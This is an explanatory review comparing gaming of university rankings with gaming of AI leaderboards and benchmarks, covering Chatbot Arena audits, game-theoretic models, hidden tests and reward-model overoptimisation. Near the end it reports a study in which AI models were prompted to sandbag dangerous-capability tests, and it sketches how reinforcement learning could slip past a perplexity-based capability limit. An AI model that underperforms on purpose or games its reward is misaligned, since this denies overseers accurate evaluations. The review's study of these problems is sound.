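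Robert Morse, who runs the U.S. News rankings, replied to this line of research in Inside Higher Ed. He said that reputation scores are stable because reputations change slowly, and that colleges with the best scores also have the best graduation and admissions data. Both points are probably true, but one would also expect both if good students had been following the ranking for decades. The research organisation NORC (2025) reviewed international rankings and still lists self-reinforcing reputation surveys among their weaknesses.

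### Sensitive weights and strange publication counts

Even with honest data and unbiased surveys, someone has to choose the weights, and two weightings that aren't obviously wrong can rank schools differently. Suppose that university A scores 90 for graduation and 70 for reputation, while B scores 80 and 82. If graduation counts for 60%, A wins by 82 to 80.8. If the two count equally, B wins by 81 to 80.

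Dasdan, Van Lare and Zivaljevic (2020), in *How Reliable Are University Rankings?*, used a computer to search for reasonable weights that would put a chosen university first in a public dataset of over 600 American universities. The search found such weights for several different universities within seconds on a laptop. This result is about the ranking formula, not how universities behave. But it means that a change of a few places is weak evidence of a change in quality, particularly where scores are close together, even though applicants respond to such changes.

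Global rankings rely heavily on research output, which creates different temptations. *Gaming the Metrics* (Meho, 2025) examined 18 universities in India, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates whose publication counts had grown by as much as 965%. Over the same period, their researchers became less likely to be the first or corresponding author, positions that usually go to those who led the work. Meho also found authors with implausibly long publication lists, groups who cited one another heavily, and rising numbers of retracted papers. Growth in research funding could explain some of the extra papers but is unlikely to explain the retractions. Meho chose these universities because their figures looked odd, so the study can't show how common the pattern is, and publication records don't reveal anyone's intentions.

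### The case for rankings

Applicants still have to choose among more than 190 accredited law schools in the United States, and few could compare them all unaided. In *Forward-Looking Academic Impact Rankings for U.S. Law Schools*, Sag (2024) therefore argues that abolishing rankings would be a mistake, even though he considers the U.S. News surveys badly designed. He would rely on citation data, which he regards as more objective. Citations are harder to sway than an opinion survey, but the universities Meho studied suggest that they can still be gamed once rank depends on them.

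A ranking can also be useful without being accurate. The legal scholar Russell Korobkin, whom Sauder and Espeland cite, argues that it helps strong students and demanding employers find each other, because both consult the same list. In a survey of 139 law firms, about 84% of respondents said they used U.S. News. Any widely read list would help these students and employers in the same way, and matching them gives schools no reason to teach better.

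A minority of administrators defended the pressure from rankings. They said it made schools accountable, pushed them to publish more about themselves and drew attention to indicators that deserved it. The majority's view is not decisive either, because people who run schools have an obvious interest in disliking outside judgement. A dean who responds to the ranking by helping more graduates find legal work has made a real improvement. But neither the interviews nor the application studies measured teaching or learning, so we can't tell from them how often rankings led to real improvements.

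The best-documented gain is better data on graduates' jobs. After the 2008 recession, unemployed graduates sued law schools over their glowing job statistics, and members of Congress threatened to regulate the schools. Espeland reports that the ABA and U.S. News then required schools to say which jobs needed a law degree, which were part-time or temporary, and which were at the school itself. Applicants got better figures, but it took lawsuits to get them, and competition for rank had helped to corrupt the old ones.

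### Does changing the formula help?

In November 2022, Yale Law School's dean, Heather Gerken, announced that the school would withdraw from the U.S. News ranking. Harvard and dozens of other law schools followed. They stopped sending data to U.S. News, but it continued to rank them using figures that the ABA makes public. Good Authority interviewed Espeland and Sauder about Yale's decision.

U.S. News also changed its formula in the 2023 edition. It cut the reputation surveys from 40% of the score to 25%, dropped spending per student, and gave jobs and bar passage (passing the exam required to practise law) more than half the weight combined. Public data with common definitions leave less room for false reporting, and a school can no longer climb by spending more. Bar passage is also closer to what students want than the number of books in the library, which U.S. News used to count. But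 the new weights also give schools more reason to raise their pass rates, which they can do by teaching better or by pushing out students who are likely to fail.

U.S. News also changed its undergraduate ranking in September 2026. It added a factor for earnings by major, and MIT replaced Princeton at the top. A change of formula can reorder universities that have stayed the same, so the new order doesn't show that MIT improved or Princeton declined. Graduates' earnings are harder for a university to misreport if they come from government records, but a university could still raise the figure by admitting students who would have earned more anyway.

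Another option is to have more rankings. Leiter Reports (2022) published an argument for several law school rankings, each suited to a different group of students, because a student who needs a well-paid job should not choose by the same list as one who wants to become a professor. The business school interviews partly support this. Sauder and Espeland warn, though, that more rankings could strengthen the idea that ranking is the proper way to judge a school.

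Avery, Glickman, Hoxby and Metrick (2013), in *A Revealed Preference Ranking of U.S. Colleges and Universities*, replaced the weighted formula with a ranking based on the college choices of 3,240 high-achieving students. They treated each choice as a tournament. If a student with offers from three colleges picks one, that college beats the other two, and a statistical model turns thousands of these results into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. A college gains nothing in this ranking by rejecting strong applicants who would probably go elsewhere, a tactic that improves its acceptance rate and the share of admitted students who enrol. To rise, it has to win students who have other offers.

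A ranking built from applicants' choices measures what applicants want, which may be good teaching, a famous name or a pleasant campus. Existing rankings also influence those choices. Sauder and Espeland reanalysed 37 interviews at a leading law school, in which over 70% of students named the school's rank among their top three reasons for choosing it. If college applicants choose in a similar way, a ranking based on their choices will partly reproduce the U.S. News list.

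## What audits, models and experiments show about AI metrics

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil made the U.S. News ranking a main example in a 2016 book on harmful algorithms. She objects mostly to its scale. She argues that a formula for judging colleges does little harm as one opinion among many, but once all colleges compete on the same formula, they spend on what it counts and neglect what it leaves out, such as keeping tuition low.

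Training an AI model usually means adjusting it to improve some number, such as its error rate, so the measure is the target from the start. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) expect this to heighten the usual risks of chasing a metric. One of their cases is essay-grading software that gives high marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. They recommend using several metrics without merging them into one score. U.S. News used many measures but added them up, so a university could still climb by working on whichever measure was easiest to change.

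Few writers compare ranked universities with AI developers directly. *Desirable Rankings* (2022) connects U.S. News to Goodhart's law, but it is about how to design rankings of institutions. The closest link is in game theory, where researchers have compared a model of AI leaderboards with an earlier model of college admissions. Most other parallels are inferences from separate evidence on universities and on AI, and no study has tested the two together.

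### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, ranks AI models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, much as Avery and colleagues turned students' college choices into a ranking. If one model leads another by 100 points, it should win about 64% of the votes between them.

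Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that Arena had an unannounced policy of letting a few developers test several variants of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The audit found no private variants from academic labs.

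Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result. Arena estimates each model's strength from a limited number of votes, so every score includes some luck, and the highest score is likely to be partly due to good luck. If all the variants are equally good and luck shifts their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will on average be about 6 points too high with two variants, 15 with ten and 20 with 27.

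Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can easily explain the gap. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may come from a real difference in quality.

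Trying several versions and keeping the best is also an ordinary way to build a better model. An evaluator can separate luck from improvement by scoring the chosen version again on fresh votes, since gains from luck will tend to disappear and real ones will remain. The same issue arose when Baylor University paid admitted students who retook the SAT. Counting each student's higher score would have raised the university's average even if nobody had learned anything between tests.

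The audit doesn't show how much Meta gained, because the scores of its private variants were not public. The simulations don't establish the size of the gain either, since the paper reports about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena. LMArena has published a response, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes the extent of the problems as debated.

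Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for private testing, such as trying out a model before its release, but they want Arena to publish every score and limit private variants, for example to three at a time. After they asked Arena in November 2024 why it showed some models to users more often than others, it published a policy promising consistent rates. But in early 2025 they still found that the most-shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company.

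These rates matter because developers can collect the prompts users send to their models. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. Developers can train on these prompts, and a better Arena score may then bring more attention and more data, a feedback loop similar to the one for ranked law schools.

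### How far ranks can move

Fleisig and colleagues measured how far manipulation could shift a ranking based on votes. Using past Arena data on 55 models, they found that each method could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and a combination by up to 45. Most models moved less. The study shows that such rankings are vulnerable, but it isn't evidence that any developer has manipulated one. The researchers also propose defences.

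Ranks can also be misleading without any manipulation. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares models' reported ranks with noise-corrected estimates of their general ability. Only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there after the correction, but about 90% of those in the top 10% did. So a leaderboard can be useful for finding strong models but unreliable for picking the best one. University rankings have the same weakness where scores are close together.

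There is less evidence about what developers intend. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of computer science researchers, seven of eight participants knew about benchmark gaming. But they spoke as users of leaderboards. The law school interviews were more informative because Sauder and Espeland spoke to the deans and administrators who made the decisions.

### Competing for rank as a game

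Game theory can show which behaviour a leaderboard rewards, even when nobody can observe the developers. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) assumes that each model has an underlying quality that its developer knows but the evaluator doesn't. A developer can raise its model's score by training on the test task, which means preparing the model for the kind of questions in the benchmark. The developer's payoff is the reward for its model's final rank minus the cost of this extra training.

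In a Nash equilibrium, no developer could do better by changing only its own spending. Suppose model A scores 80 and model B scores 79 without extra training. First place is worth $10 million more than second, and each added point costs $1 million. B's developer spends a little over $1 million to overtake A. A's developer then pays to retake the lead, and the contest continues until one of them would have to spend more than first place is worth. That developer does better by spending nothing. The other can then cut its spending too, but this makes it cheap to overtake again, so no pair of budgets is a Nash equilibrium.

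Chen and colleagues prove that no stable outcome exists whenever some developer can overtake the model just above its own for less than the higher rank is worth. The theorem covers "pure" strategies, in which each developer chooses one level of effort instead of randomising. If a stable outcome does exist, nobody does any extra training and the models rank in order of quality. Their analysis therefore predicts a continuing arms race rather than a settled but wrong ranking. The race is most likely where scores are close together, as on a benchmark that most leading models have nearly mastered, or where one place makes a large difference to the reward. In university rankings, the cutoff for the top 50 is one such place.

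Their remedy is tune-before-test. The evaluator gives every model the same extra training on the benchmark's task before scoring it. Extra training has diminishing returns, so once every model has had plenty of it, a developer gains little by adding more. With enough of this shared training, their theoretical model has a stable outcome in which developers do no extra training of their own and the benchmark ranks models by quality.

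The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5, a family of models of different sizes, using a benchmark of commonsense questions about pronouns. They used a model's size as a stand-in for its quality. Without shared training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, changing it would take at least 384,668 more, a figure extrapolated from fitted curves. The experiment covers only one family of models. The method also requires developers to let an evaluator train their models, and companies that keep their models private may refuse.

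Other assumptions give different results. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2022) models applicants competing for college places. It treats them as a continuous population, so no one reacts to a particular rival. In the model, everyone's effort leaves the order of rewards unchanged. Strong applicants still come out ahead, but many people put in effort that doesn't improve their chances. Adding some randomness to admissions reduces the pressure but leaves the college worse off.

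*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who want to win as many comparisons as possible and whose spending builds real abilities such as maths or coding. In this model, a small improvement brings a small reward instead of a sudden jump in rank, and stable outcomes can exist if the returns to spending diminish fast enough. In data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, developers improved most where they lagged but kept their own strengths, even as the top of the ranking became more crowded. So competition for rank need not make all models alike. But when the top is crowded, less spending is needed to overtake a rival, and this is the condition that leads to an arms race in the model by Chen and colleagues.

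### Hidden tests and hidden weights

An evaluator can also keep developers from knowing what it will test. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies a game in which the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed test, a developer does best by training for that test and ignoring everything else. The paper proves that no published, fixed test that omits some of these tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society.

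If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a hidden collection, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might come up. Suppose the collection contains maths and law but not medicine. A developer that doesn't know this may work on medicine too, so the evaluator encourages progress on a task it never thought to include. Hiding the collection works best when the developer's guess about the test is close to what users need.

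Each use of the test reveals some of its content. In the model, the upper limit on the resulting harm is proportional to m / (m + N), where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and N is the number of tasks that matter. If N is 400 and each round reveals 8 tasks, the fraction is about 0.17 after 10 rounds and 0.5 after 50. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows this increase, but a score based on fewer tasks is noisier. More noise also increases the benefit of submitting several variants and publishing the best.

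The evaluator can recover by finding gaps in its test and adding tasks to fill them. When Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds using data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, the harm kept growing under a fixed test but peaked and then declined when the evaluator kept correcting the test. The simulated developers followed a mathematical model, and real ones may guess badly or react slowly. Hidden tests also reduce accountability, because outsiders can't check the questions.

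U.S. News also hides the weights it gives to its five bands of class size. In a model by the economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer, whom Truong and colleagues cite, hidden weights can discourage gaming when people don't know which measure to work on. But universities know where each band begins and that smaller classes score higher, so capping a class at 19 students helps whatever the exact weights are. U.S. News would need to hide what it measures to get the effect of a hidden AI test, and that is hard while universities supply the figures.

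### When training pushes a proxy too far

Leaderboards put pressure on developers, but training can exploit a proxy directly. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when a language model is optimised too much for a reward model's score. They used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised a language model's answers for a small reward model's score, that score kept rising, but the large reward model's score rose at first and then fell.

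*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives one mathematical reason why the true goal can get worse. It starts from the same equation as regressional Goodhart, measure M = goal G + error. If the errors follow a bell curve, choosing a higher M still tends to bring a somewhat higher G. But if huge errors are common enough compared with very high values of G, a higher M tends to bring a lower G among the top scores, because an extreme score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a high G.

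An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows a milder failure. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Arena. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data had little benefit on other tasks, but general ability didn't collapse as it did in the reward-model experiment. This is direct evidence that training on the test task can raise a score, though it doesn't show how much any company has done so.

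In the reward-model experiment, the researchers had a second score for comparison, so they could see where to stop. But a college that shrinks its classes to raise its U.S. News ranking has no agreed measure of learning to show when further cuts stop helping.

### How far the comparison holds

A training process can exploit a measure even if nobody intends it to. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks. One describes a model that identified collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but did so by detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance fell by more than 20%. In the Columbia case, it matters whether someone knowingly reported a false figure. A similar question about intent applies to AI developers,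 who decide what to train on and which scores to publish, but not to the X-ray model itself.

AI scores should be easier to check than university rankings, because an evaluator can give a model new questions the same day. Thaddeus had to reconstruct Columbia's class sizes from a directory, and nobody can rerun a university's year with different students. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on programming problems that a competition website rated as easy. According to Eriksson and colleagues, it regularly solved problems posted before September 5, 2021, but none of those posted later. This suggests it had memorised the earlier answers.

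Evaluators often lack what they need for such checks. Eriksson and colleagues cite one study in which only 4 of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with the scripts needed to reproduce their results, and another in which only 9 of 30 models had reports on how far their training data overlapped with the test data. Outside evaluators also usually see only a model's answers, not its inner workings. AI metrics do have an advantage over university rankings, but it depends on what developers disclose.

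An inflated score doesn't mean the ability is absent. Columbia overstated its share of small classes, but most of its classes were small. A model that scores 90% on a familiar test and 80% on new questions can still answer most of the new ones. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, larger models kept their lead over smaller ones after equal training, so shared preparation did not erase real differences. But the GPT-4 result on new programming problems shows that an apparent ability can sometimes vanish, at least on one kind of task, and only a fresh test can show whether that has happened.

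Universities almost always want a higher score, but AI developers may sometimes want a lower one on tests of dangerous abilities, because a poor result could help them avoid regulation. Deliberate underperformance of this kind is called *sandbagging*. In a 2024 study that Eriksson and colleagues describe, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally on tests of harmless ones. If a developer had a reason to hide an ability, a low score is therefore weak evidence that the ability is missing.

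### Perplexity as a limit

This reversed incentive would also arise if AI companies agreed to limit how capable their models may become. Suppose they measured capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower the number. Under the limit, a company's models could not go below a set perplexity unless the company showed that it had adequate safeguards.

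Companies could get around such a limit with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. This could make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it any better at predicting text, so its perplexity would stay within the limit.
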